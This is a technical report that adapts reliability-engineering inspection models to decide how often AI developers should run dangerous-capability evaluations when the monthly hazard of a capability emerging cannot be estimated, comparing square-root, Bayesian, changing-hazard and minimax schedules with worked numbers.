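# Scheduling dangerous-capability evaluations when the hazard of emergence is unknown

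## Timing evaluations when the hazard cannot be estimated

AI developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network without human direction. Each result applies to one model on one date. Models change afterward through further training, new tools and new ways of prompting, so developers repeat the tests, and someone has to decide how often. Frequent testing takes money and scarce specialists' time, but if tests are infrequent, a model may have a dangerous capability for months while its developer treats it as safe.

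The right frequency for evaluations depends on how likely the capability is to appear in a given month, and nobody can estimate that credibly. The developer has never seen the capability in its own models, and the models in which it might appear do not exist yet. A factory maintenance planner, by contrast, can often estimate how likely a part is to fail from the failure records of many similar parts.

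An evaluation round is one full set of tests for a dangerous capability, in which evaluators make a serious effort to bring out what the model can do. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) describes the usual core of the work as assembling adversarial prompts, scoring the model's responses for harmfulness, and comparing the results with those of earlier versions or with a threshold. The effort matters because, as Kaur also points out, the observed harm rate depends on how evaluators elicit and score the behaviour as well as on the model.

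A developer gets no signal when a model gains a dangerous capability between evaluation rounds. Work done after training can add such a capability to a model that passed its last round. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that scores developers' safety policies, reports that Microsoft repeats its assessments every six months for this reason but does not link the frequency to effective compute. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, which puts models trained by different methods on one scale. For example, an algorithm that gets the same performance from half the computation doubles the effective compute of the same hardware budget. A developer could schedule rounds by effective compute, but calendar months are sufficient for the basic model.

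### The inspection model

Reliability engineers met the same problem in machinery, where equipment failure corresponds to the emergence of a dangerous capability. Equipment can fail without any outward sign, and its owner learns of the failure only at the next inspection. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan worked out the best inspection times for such equipment in 1963, and *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance* (Chipoyera, 2017) sets out their results. The owner pays a fixed cost for each inspection and another for each unit of time a failure goes undetected, and wants to minimize the expected total.

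The hazard, λ, is the chance per month that the capability appears, given that it has not appeared yet. The interval, τ, is the time between consecutive evaluation rounds, so the evaluation frequency is 1/τ. Detection delay is the time from when the capability appears to the round that finds it. A round costs c, and each month of detection delay costs d.

Suppose that λ is constant and known. A developer who holds a round every τ months pays c/τ a month for testing. If the capability appears, it is about equally likely to do so at any moment between two rounds, so the average delay is half an interval, a figure that the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* also gives. That delay costs dτ/2. Emergence happens at a rate of λ a month, which makes the expected monthly cost of delay λdτ/2. Together:

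C(τ) = c/τ + λdτ/2

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The derivative, −c/τ² + λd/2, is zero at

τ* = √(2c/(λd))

and putting τ* back into the formula gives the lowest attainable cost, √(2cdλ) a month.

If c = 1 and d = 50, a month of undetected capability does as much damage as fifty rounds cost. These values are illustrative, not measured. With λ = 0.01, roughly a 1% chance of emergence each month, the best interval is √(2/(0.01 × 50)) = 2 months. The cost is then 1 a month, half for rounds and half for delay, which is always the split at the best interval. A hazard four times as high would halve the interval and double the cost.

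Only the ratio of d to c affects the interval, which helps because d, the value placed on harm, is the least certain number in the formula. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes the objection that cost-benefit analysis struggles with effects on the public good and with harms that are hard to quantify. That objection is valid here too, but the square root reduces the effect of errors in d. A developer who sets d at a quarter of its true value tests half as often as it should.

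The monthly formula skips a step, because a given capability appears only once. Barlow and his co-authors counted the total cost up to discovery. If the capability was absent at the last round, the next one finds it with probability 1 − e^(−λτ). The expected number of rounds is therefore 1/(1 − e^(−λτ)), and the expected time of discovery is τ times that number. The capability itself takes 1/λ months to appear on average, and the difference between the two times is the expected detection delay. The expected total is

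(c + dτ)/(1 − e^(−λτ)) − d/λ

which is lowest where e^(λτ) − λτ = 1 + λc/d. Replacing e^(λτ) with the first terms of its series, 1 + λτ + (λτ)²/2, turns this condition into the square-root rule. The replacement is accurate when λτ is small, meaning that emergence within any one interval is unlikely. In the example the exact answer is 1.99 months instead of 2, and even at a hazard of 0.1 a month the error is only about 1 per cent.

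Other assumptions carry over less well from machinery to AI. Barlow and his co-authors showed that equal spacing is best when the hazard is constant. Under a condition on the failure distribution that goes with a rising hazard, the best gaps between inspections never lengthen and may shrink, so a developer who expects each generation of models to be more dangerous than the last has a reason to evaluate more often over time. The best schedule also depends on the horizon, T, the period it has to cover. Chipoyera found that even with a constant hazard, evenly spaced inspections may not be the most profitable schedule over a finite horizon, although the loss may not be serious for the family of distributions he examined.

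The standard model also assumes that inspections take no time, that they never miss, and that the loss stops at discovery. In practice, an evaluation round may occupy a team for weeks, and any test of what a model can do may miss a capability. A developer who finds a capability still needs time to add safeguards or withdraw the model, but if that response takes the same time whenever the discovery comes, it adds a constant to the loss and does not change the best interval.

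The assumption that loss is proportional to delay matters more. Under the term λdτ/2, the sixth month of delay is no worse than the first. Suppose instead that the damage after t months is kt², perhaps because more people learn how to use the capability. The average loss per emergence is then kτ²/3, and minimising c/τ + λkτ²/3 gives an interval equal to the cube root of 3c/(2λk). Long gaps become much more harmful, but the developer still needs λ to choose the interval.

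### Thirty-six months without an event

If a developer has run evaluation rounds for 36 months without finding the capability, and the monthly hazard λ was constant, the probability of that result is e^(−36λ). This probability falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 3/36, or 0.083 a month, which is the upper 95 per cent confidence bound. The bound of 3/n after n trials with no event is called the rule of three, and is familiar in medicine from a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues presented the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death, and reminded them that a complication absent from a series may still happen. They gave the rule for n above 30, and 36 months is just above that threshold.

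The bound offers little reassurance. Three years without an event do not exclude a hazard of 0.083 a month, which means a 63 per cent chance that the capability appears within a year. The bound falls slowly with waiting. Lowering it to 0.01 a month would take 300 months (25 years) without an event, and lowering it to 0.001 would take 250 years.

A record of 36 months without emergence gives no useful lower bound on the hazard. Such a record has a probability of 70 per cent if the monthly hazard is 0.01 and 96 per cent if it is 0.001, and the probability approaches 100 per cent as the hazard shrinks.

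Kaur measures the value of a clean result by how much it should shift the odds between two hypotheses. In one of Kaur's examples, 520 prompts without a harmful response multiply the odds of a harm rate of 0.001 against one of 0.0005 by 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. By the same calculation, 36 months with no dangerous capability found shift the odds between monthly hazards of 0.01 and 0.001 by a factor of about 1.4 in favour of the lower one, which is weak evidence. However, Kaur counts prompts within an evaluation, while the hazard is a rate per month. A developer who adds ten thousand prompts to a round can learn more about the current model, but still has the same number of months of data for estimating the hazard.

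One alternative to a bound is a best guess. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson object that the rule of three gives only a worst case, and they propose 2/(5n) as an estimate, which is 0.011 a month here. A Bayesian would start with a prior, a probability distribution for the hazard before any data, and update it on the fact that no event has been observed. Because the monthly cost is linear in λ, the square-root rule uses only the mean of the updated distribution.

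But the mean depends heavily on the prior. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) examined a family of priors, Beta(a, a), that includes those usually used to express ignorance. After 167 patients without a bad reaction to a drug, the upper 95 per cent point for the risk ranged from 1.8 per cent to arbitrarily close to zero, depending on a. Applying the same priors to 36 quiet months, with each month as one trial, gives the spread below.

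| Reading of 36 quiet months | Hazard per month | Best interval in months (c = 1, d = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of three, upper bound | 0.083 | 0.7 |
| Beta(1, 1) prior, mean | 0.026 | 1.2 |
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, mean | 0.014 | 1.7 |
| Formula of Quigley and colleagues | 0.011 | 1.9 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior, mean | 0.003 | 3.8 |

The longest interval is more than five times the shortest, although every row uses the same data. Winkler and colleagues concluded that analysts should stop claiming ignorance and put what they know into the prior. That was good advice in their example, a new contrast agent for radiology, because an older agent was known to have caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Basing the prior on that history lowered the upper 95 per cent point from 1.8 per cent to 0.11 per cent. A developer watching for the first appearance of a capability has no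 comparable record on which to base a prior.

Even a very long record would leave a worse problem, because the bound of 0.083 describes the future only if past and future models share one hazard. The next model may have more compute and better tools, which would raise the hazard, and the developer may also have removed dangerous material from the training data, which would lower it. Econometricians call this an identification problem, which *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) describes as a problem of inference that does not diminish as the sample grows. The standard example is a survey in which some people refuse to answer. Interviewing more people at the same refusal rate reveals nothing about those who refuse. Likewise, more quiet months with today's models narrow the estimate only for those models. Applying the estimate to future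 models requires an assumption about how the hazard changes, which the record cannot supply.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

Since Frank Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), many writers have distinguished risk, where one can state the odds, from uncertainty, where one cannot. Deep uncertainty means that nobody can defend a single probability distribution. The definition in *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* also covers cases where the parties to a decision each hold a prior but cannot agree on one. Dominitz and Manski describe the formal counterpart, in which the decision maker specifies the possible states of the world but assigns them no probabilities.

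Experts in Uncertainty's *Deep Uncertainty* records that many analysts see no need for new methods, because they consider subjective probability sufficient when combined with careful sensitivity analysis. They have a decent case, since a developer who tests every two months at the costs above is acting as though the hazard were 0.01, and might as well state that number and debate it. Dominitz and Manski would answer that a prior with little credible basis is a form of "incredible certitude", Manski's term for firm belief without a foundation. The Bayesian approach seems reasonable for someone who decides alone and answers to no one. But a testing schedule must also satisfy regulators and customers, who may start from different rows of the table and will still disagree after three years in which tests find nothing.

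Chipoyera traces reliability research on completely unknown failure distributions to Derman in 1961. The abstract of *Optimal Scheduling of Replacement and Inspection* covers a situation closer to the AI developer's, in which the planner knows the form of the distribution but not the failure rate. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a minimax solution for an unknown probability of failure.

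A developer who cannot assign a probability to the hazard can choose a schedule by minimax, minimax regret or info-gap analysis. Under minimax, the developer picks the schedule with the lowest worst-case loss. Under minimax regret, the developer compares each schedule's loss with that of the best schedule for each possible hazard, and picks the schedule whose largest excess loss is smallest. In info-gap analysis, the developer sets a limit on loss and looks for the schedule that stays within it under the largest error in the estimated hazard. This applies the general question in Technion's *Info-gap Theory of Decision* of how wrong data and models can be before a decision stops being adequate. Decision theory, as Dominitz and Manski present it, does not rank minimax regret above minimax, or either of them above the Bayesian rule. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*,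 the suitability of decision methods for deep uncertainty remains largely untested for frontier AI.

Minimax and regret both require a range of hazards. The running example uses 0.001 to 0.1 a month, which corresponds to average waits of 83 years to ten months. The upper end is slightly above the rule-of-three bound of 0.083 because the hazard may be higher for future models than for past ones. Like the costs, the range is illustrative. A developer who sets the range too narrow reintroduces the unfounded certainty that the exercise was meant to avoid, and setting it too wide discards information the developer has, which Dominitz and Manski call "nihilist".

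Even without probabilities, a range of possible hazards rules out some schedules. The interval between evaluations can be so short that lengthening it would reduce the expected loss at every hazard in the range, or so long that shortening it would do the same. Decision theorists call such choices dominated and discard them. Between those limits, which interval is better depends on the hazard.

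## How much the best interval changes across plausible hazards

The best interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the hazard, so a hazard estimate that is wrong by a factor of 100 changes the interval only by a factor of 10. With c = 1 and d = 50, the best interval is 6.3 months at a hazard of 0.001 a month, 2 months at 0.01, and 0.63 months (19 days) at 0.1. Over the same range, the lowest attainable cost rises tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.2 a month.

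Uncertainty about the severity d has the same effect as uncertainty about the hazard λ, because the rule depends only on their product. If d could be anything from 5 to 500, λd spans a 10,000-fold range and the best interval spans a hundredfold range, from 20 months down to 6 days. The table gives the best interval in months, again with c = 1.

| Hazard per month | d = 5 | d = 50 | d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
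| 0.001 | 20 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.63 | 0.20 |

A two-month interval works equally well for an unlikely capability that would do great damage (top right) and a likely one that would do little (bottom left). Two advisers who disagree about both likelihood and damage can therefore agree on a schedule, if the one who thinks the capability is less likely also thinks it would do more damage.

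Small errors in the interval raise the expected cost very little. In *New approximate solutions per unit of time for periodically checked systems*, Rodrigues Dias (2006) compared a simple formula for the interval with the exact optimum under several kinds of hazard. In one case the formula's interval was 13.6 per cent too long, but the expected cost rose by only 0.6 per cent. A developer using the square-root rule would set an interval too long by the same proportion if the true hazard were 29 per cent higher than assumed. Misjudging the hazard by a factor of ten or a hundred raises the expected cost far more, and the loss from using a single compromise interval is calculated in a later section.

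### Which hazards belong on the list

These figures assume that the hazard stays the same from month to month. To find out which other patterns are possible, a developer can ask what would have to happen for the capability to appear, and whether that event depends on the passage of time, on compute, or on something outside the company. Four answers are hard to rule out:

- The hazard is constant. The developer keeps changing prompts, tools and fine-tuning at a steady pace, and any change might be the one that adds the capability.
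- The hazard rises steadily as models improve, for example by doubling every few months.
- The hazard is concentrated near an unknown compute level. Models trained with much less compute almost never have the capability, and models trained with much more almost always do.
- The capability arrives in a sudden jump. On a single date, an event such as the discovery of a better prompting technique gives the capability to models already in use.

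The last two patterns both involve abrupt change, but developers have different information about each. They know how much compute they have used, even if they do not know where the threshold lies, but they have no comparable way to tell how close someone else is to a discovery. A developer should keep a pattern on the list until evidence contradicts it, but can drop one that would lead to the same schedule as another.

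### Do capabilities appear suddenly?

The idea of a threshold in scale became prominent in 2022, when Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models" (quoted in *Emergence*, 2025). In their tests, models performed at chance level up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it.

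Schaeffer and colleagues objected in 2023 that the choice of metric may create the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents both positions, noting that exact-match accuracy jumps while the probability that a model gives to each correct token (a word or part of a word) follows a smooth curve. For example, suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. When the chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the chance of a correct answer rises from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent to 60 per cent.

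The objection is of limited help in scheduling evaluations, because many dangerous tasks are themselves all-or-nothing. An attack that needs ten steps fails if one of them fails, so the danger can arrive quickly even when the underlying skill has grown smoothly. If the skill does grow smoothly, though, measuring it may give warning of the danger.

Better metrics do not smooth every jump. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that 8 per cent of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, stayed abrupt. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 of them, or 39 per cent. On the other 28, or 61 per cent, performance variously jumped, fell with scale, rose and fell, varied noisily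 or showed no trend. The 61 per cent therefore measures unpredictability in general and overstates how common sudden emergence is.

Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one group's models and an irregular one in the other's, although the groups had used several of the same training datasets. A trend that a developer measures in one set of models may therefore not hold in the next.

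The relationship between a model's capabilities and its pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, is more consistent. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that this relationship stays the same across changes of size and architecture, as long as the training data don't change. This gives some support for a threshold, since a capability would then appear at roughly the same loss each time. But developers change their data between generations of models, and the threshold may move when they do.

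### How much is chance?

Most studies of scale train one model of each size, which hides how much the results depend on chance. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models many times, changing only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its data. One task was to add numbers longer than any in the training set, with 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some models generalising well and others poorly. As size increased, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of successful models rose gradually.

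The same researchers then tested Qwen2.5, a family of pretrained language models. Training large models from scratch dozens of times would have cost too much, so they reset the final layers of each model and trained it further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most copies of the half-billion-parameter model scored near zero. At 10 per cent, the copies split into two groups, one near zero and the other at or above the level of guessing. Above 20 per cent, every copy scored roughly at the level of guessing or better. A model three times as large did so consistently at 10 per cent.

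The split remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure of loss, so a crude metric cannot fully explain it. However, much of the difference came from whether a model had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all, which is a modest skill.

In the addition experiments, no model below a minimum size succeeded. Above that size, each training run had a chance of success that rose with model size. If the hazard of emergence follows the same pattern, a developer who trains one large model a year faces most of its hazard at those yearly training runs, with smaller contributions from updates in between.

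Chance also affects when a capability appears during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds each. On a task that required repeating an earlier pattern, the probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. The timing of this rise varied from seed to seed, though larger models learned the task earlier on average. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did.

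Other work found less variation. *PolyPythias* (2025), which also covers ten seeds at five sizes of Pythia, concludes that training is largely stable, with some exceptions. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint by a single author, trained 30 two-layer models with identical settings and recorded when each learned to copy repeated sequences. The slowest took only 1.31 times as long as the fastest. Five Pythia runs that shared their main training settings all acquired the same ability at about 2.1 billion tokens of training text, but the previous saved copy dated from 1.07 billion tokens, so the comparison could not reveal differences smaller than a factor of two.

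The findings are compatible if luck matters most when a model is only just able to learn a capability. The smaller Pythia models sometimes failed to learn a skill that every larger one learned, and runs of the smaller Qwen model split into two groups while runs of the larger one did not. Nobody has tested this at the frontier with dozens of full training runs, but if the pattern also holds there, timing will be hardest to predict for the capabilities that a developer is watching for.

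Changes to the training recipe can shift the moment of emergence far more than chance does. In another part of Howe's work, which used 466 runs on small arithmetic and image tasks, deliberate changes to training shifted it by up to about a hundredfold. A developer that alters its recipe with each generation could therefore face a narrow threshold whose position is uncertain by orders of magnitude.

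Howe did forecast emergence in the small language models, using an internal change that came a median of 975 training steps earlier, about 15 per cent of the run. The method requires researchers to already understand how the model carries out the capability. A later section covers warning signals of this kind. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers disagree about how unpredictable emergence is and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make it easier to forecast.

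The same report gives an example of a jump that came from prompting rather than scale. Models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. A technique like that can give an existing model a new skill as soon as people discover it, regardless of the model's training compute.

This evidence doesn't support a constant hazard over several generations of models, because larger models learned more and learned it sooner. A constant hazard is still plausible over a shorter period in which a developer keeps one base model and changes only what surrounds it.

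### How fast the hazard might rise

No one has measured how the hazard of a dangerous capability grows. The nearest substitute is the growth of general capability, and the best-known measure of that is the time horizon developed by METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In the original paper, Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and co-authors (2025) found that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that growth might have sped up in 2024.

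Later estimates are shorter. METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 109 days on its old set of tasks and 89 days on a revised set, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimate by almost a fifth. METR published a further update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

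A single step in this series is hard to interpret because the estimates can be very uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier. METR's confidence interval for the model, however, ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little means of finding the upper limit of its horizon.

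Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also disputes what the horizon measures, arguing that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can score. He cites OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real research tasks that its models complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implies. METR's own update lends him some support. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review.

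The relevant trend depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer network resembles the tasks on which progress has been fast, because the attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked. Planning a long covert operation may depend more on judgment. A developer watching for both has reason to allow for different rates of growth.

Growth may itself speed up. Newsroom America also mentions a claim, from a heavily redacted METR study, that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If the hazard is proportional to the pace of research, doubling that pace doubles the monthly hazard and shortens the best interval by 29 per cent.

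### A testing frequency for a changing hazard

A developer who knows how the hazard changes can work out how the testing frequency should change with it. J. B. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* solves this problem by assuming that checks are frequent enough to be described by a smooth function n(t), the number of rounds per month at time t.

Let f(t) be the probability density of the capability appearing at time t, and S(t) the probability that it has not appeared by then. The hazard is h(t) = f(t)/S(t). The developer goes on paying for rounds as long as the capability has not appeared, so the expected cost of testing around time t is c·n(t)·S(t) per month. If the capability appears at time t, the gap between rounds is 1/n(t) and the average delay is half of that, which costs d/(2n(t)). The expected total is therefore the integral over time of

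c·n(t)·S(t) + d·f(t)/(2n(t))

The value of n at one moment does not affect the cost at any other, so the developer can minimise the expression separately for each t. Setting its derivative with respect to n(t) to zero gives c·S(t) = d·f(t)/(2n(t)²), and solving for n(t) gives

n(t) = √(d·h(t)/(2c))

If the hazard is constant, this is the square-root rule written as a frequency. To turn the frequency into dates, the developer adds up n(t) from the start and holds a round of evaluations each time the running total reaches a whole number.

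The smooth approximation adds little to the expected cost when the hazard changes gently. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, tested it on equipment whose hazard rises from zero and then levels off. It scheduled the first inspection at 114 time units, compared with the exact optimum of 123, and its expected cost was about 0.5 per cent above the minimum.

Suppose the hazard starts at 0.001 a month and grows in proportion to METR's time horizon. The next table applies Keller's frequency to the first 18 months, with c = 1 and d = 50 as before. The 3.6-month row also covers METR's earlier estimate of 109 days.

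| Doubling time of the hazard | Hazard after 18 months | Rounds in the first 18 months | Interval at month 18, in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 0.001 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| 7 months | 0.006 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 3.6 months | 0.032 | 7.6 | 1.1 |
| 89 days | 0.071 | 9.9 | 0.7 |

All four developers begin with the same hazard, but a year and a half later one of them should be testing eight times as often as another. The hazard would rise from 0.001 to 0.1, the whole range of the running example, in 19 months if it doubled every 89 days, and in just under four years if it doubled every seven months. A hundredfold range is therefore not too wide for a schedule meant to last several years, even if the developer were sure of the hazard today.

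Some developers will prefer evenly spaced rounds, which are simpler to plan and audit. The best interval between such rounds depends almost entirely on the average wait until the capability appears. Rodrigues Dias examined hazards that were constant, rising, falling, and high at both ends of a machine's life. He started from a rule that, in this report's notation, is τ = √(2·(c/d)·average wait). His refined version came within about 1 per cent of the lowest cost in every case he tabulated. He assumed that the owner repairs each failure and starts again, but this makes almost no difference to the interval at the costs in the running example.

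A constant hazard of 0.001 a month gives an average wait of 83 years. If the hazard starts at that level but keeps doubling every seven months, the average wait falls to 41 months, and if it doubles every 89 days, the wait falls to 21 months. The best fixed intervals are then 1.3 and 0.9 months, compared with 6.3 months for the constant hazard. A developer who estimates today's hazard correctly but ignores its growth would therefore test far too rarely. Keller's changing frequency has a lower expected total cost than the best fixed interval, by about a fifth in the first case and about a quarter in the second, because it schedules fewer rounds early on, when they are less likely to find something.

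### Where the formula breaks down

Cutting Keller's problem off at a fixed date can leave it without a best solution. *A note on checking schedules with finite horizon* (Viscolani, 1991) identified this oversight in two textbooks, whose versions count the cost of inspections only if a failure happens before that date. Inspections near the end therefore add almost nothing to the calculated cost, and the owner can always improve the schedule by adding more. Counting the cost of every round until the capability appears or the period ends, as in a developer's budget, fixes this problem and restores Keller's inspection frequency.

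The method fails more seriously when the hazard changes abruptly. Keller's argument depends on the hazard being roughly constant between one round and the next, which isn't true when there is a threshold or a jump. Suppose a developer expects a new technique to become public on a known day, with an even chance that it will give its model a dangerous capability, and the hazard is zero at all other times. Keller's frequency for that day is very high, about 23 rounds a month, but over one day the running total reaches only 0.75. A round is due only when the total reaches one, so the developer never holds a round, and a capability that appeared would stay hidden indefinitely. The sensible schedule is clearly one round on the following day. For a spike of this size, the method fails whenever the window is shorter than about two days.

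A developer can fix that case by hand because the date of the spike is known. If the date is unknown, there is no h(t) to put into the formula. A probability distribution over the date would give a smooth hazard, and Keller's frequency would work again. But the schedule would then depend almost entirely on that distribution, and the evidence on thresholds gives little guidance for choosing it.

A mistake here costs much more than a mistake in choosing a constant hazard. Suppose a developer is confident that its models will reach a critical compute level in the third year, so it holds no evaluation rounds in the first two. If the capability appears in month 6, the developer discovers it no earlier than month 24. That 18-month delay costs 900 in the running example, the same as 900 evaluation rounds. A developer testing every two months would have found the capability within two months of its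 appearance, at a cost of at most 100 for the delay plus twelve rounds over the first two years. When the distribution is unknown, Keller's minimax solution assumes the worst case.

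## Minimax schedules for an event with unknown timing

The minimax schedule, the one with the lowest worst-case cost, is easy to find when the hazard is constant and lies between 0.001 and 0.1 a month. At any interval τ, the monthly cost c/τ + λdτ/2 rises with the hazard λ, so the worst case is always the top of the range. The developer therefore tests every 0.63 months, the best interval for a hazard of 0.1. This interval depends only on the top of the range, which nobody knows exactly. Moving it to 0.2 would shorten the interval to 0.45 months.

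A constant hazard also leaves out thresholds and sudden jumps. To guard against these, a developer can drop the hazard and assume only that the capability may appear at any time before the horizon T, or not at all. The best schedule then depends on how the developer pays for the rounds.

### A fixed number of rounds

Suppose the developer has paid for n rounds in advance and will hold the last one at T. Detection is delayed most when the capability appears just after a round, because it then goes undetected until the next one. The gaps between rounds, including the one before the first round, add up to T, so the longest is at least T/n, and only equal spacing achieves this minimum. Twelve rounds in 12 months should therefore be a month apart, so that the capability cannot go undetected for more than a month.

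If the developer also chooses n, the rounds cost nc and the longest delay costs dT/n. The total is lowest near n = √(dT/c). For a year in the running example (c = 1, d = 50), that is 24.5. Either 24 or 25 rounds, about one every two weeks, gives a worst-case cost of 49.

### Paying only until discovery

Reliability engineers usually assume that inspections stop once one finds the failure. Derman solved this version for an unknown failure distribution in 1961. *Minimax inspection strategies for single unit systems* (Beichelt, 1981) gives the solution, with a proof, for any loss that increases with delay.

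Let x_k be the date of round k, with x_0 = 0. If the capability appears just after round k − 1, the developer pays for k rounds and a delay of one full gap:

kc + d(x_k − x_(k−1))

With 24 equally spaced rounds, this cost is 26 if the capability appears at the very start and 49 if it appears just after the 23rd round. The developer can therefore lower the worst case by lengthening the early gaps and shortening the late ones. The worst case is lowest when every gap has the same worst-case cost. This requires each gap to be shorter than the one before by c/d, which is 0.02 months, or about 15 hours, in the example.

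No other schedule with the same number of rounds has a lower worst case. Such a schedule would need an earlier first round, which would require an earlier second round, and so on through the last. The last gap would then start earlier but still end at T, so it would be longer and its worst case would be higher than in the original schedule.

Because the gaps add up to T, the first one is T/n + (n − 1)c/(2d). The last gap must be positive, so n(n − 1) < 2dT/c, and Beichelt proves that the largest such n is best. For a year the right-hand side is 1,200, so n is 35, the first gap is 0.68 months and the worst-case cost is 35.1. The next table compares this schedule with equal spacing and with a 25-round schedule whose gaps also shrink by 0.02 months each time. Its last column gives the worst-case cost if the developer has to pay for every scheduled round, even after finding the capability.

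| Schedule for 12 months | First gap (months) | Last gap (months) | Worst case, paying until discovery | Worst case, paying for all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 rounds, equal gaps | 0.50 | 0.50 | 49 | 49 |
| 25 rounds, shrinking gaps | 0.72 | 0.24 | 37 | 61 |
| 35 rounds, shrinking gaps | 0.68 | 0.003 | 35.1 | 69.1 |

The 35-round schedule would be hard to follow exactly. It has ten rounds in the first six months and 25 in the last six months, including six in the final week, and the last two are only two hours apart. The 25-round version avoids most of this crowding, and its worst case is only about 5 per cent higher.

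If the loss is not proportional to delay, the damage done in each gap, rather than the gap's length, falls by c from one gap to the next. For instance, when damage grows with the square of the delay, the gaps shrink slowly at first and quickly toward the end.

### The same schedule as a smooth frequency

Keller's frequency for a known hazard has a minimax counterpart, also in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*. Derman's condition leads to such a frequency in two steps. As before, n(t) is the number of rounds per month at time t. Let N(t) be the number held so far. A gap then lasts 1/n(t), and the worst-case cost at time t is

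cN(t) + d/n(t)

This has to stay constant over time. Its rate of change is therefore zero, which means that 1/n(t)² must fall at a steady rate of 2c/d. If it reaches zero at the horizon,

n(t) = √(d/(2c(T − t)))

The frequency is inversely proportional to the square root of the time left. In the one-year example, it starts at 1.4 rounds a month, reaches 5 a month when one month remains, and grows without limit at the end. Using the average delay in a gap, which is half the gap's length, would replace the 2 in the formula with a 4 and leave the shape of the schedule unchanged.

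In *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown*, Leung (2001) used Keller's inspection density to derive four minimax schedules. One is for the basic model, and the others allow for inspections that take time, inspections that can miss a failure, or both. Inspection time is especially relevant to AI because a developer whose evaluation rounds each occupy a team for two weeks cannot hold six of them in the last week of the year.

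### Why the rounds crowd toward the end

Derman's schedule requires no assumption about when the capability will appear. It is nevertheless identical to the schedule that a developer would choose if certain that the capability would appear before the horizon, with every moment equally likely. To see this, let g_k be the length of gap k. The chance that the capability appears in that gap is g_k/T, and the average cost if it does is kc + dg_k/2. The expected cost is the sum over all gaps of

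(g_k/T)(kc + dg_k/2)

A small increase in gap k raises this sum in proportion to kc + dg_k. If that quantity were larger for one gap than for another, the developer could reduce the sum by shortening that gap and lengthening the other by the same amount. At the optimum, the quantity is therefore the same for every gap, which is Derman's condition.

If a capability is certain to arrive by T and equally likely to arrive at any moment before then, its hazard at time t is 1/(T − t). In the one-year example, the hazard starts at 0.083 a month, passes 0.1 after two months and reaches 1 a month when one month is left. For the last ten months, Derman's schedule therefore suits a higher hazard than any in the running example. A developer who adopts the schedule to avoid forecasting ends up testing as if they had made a very pessimistic forecast.

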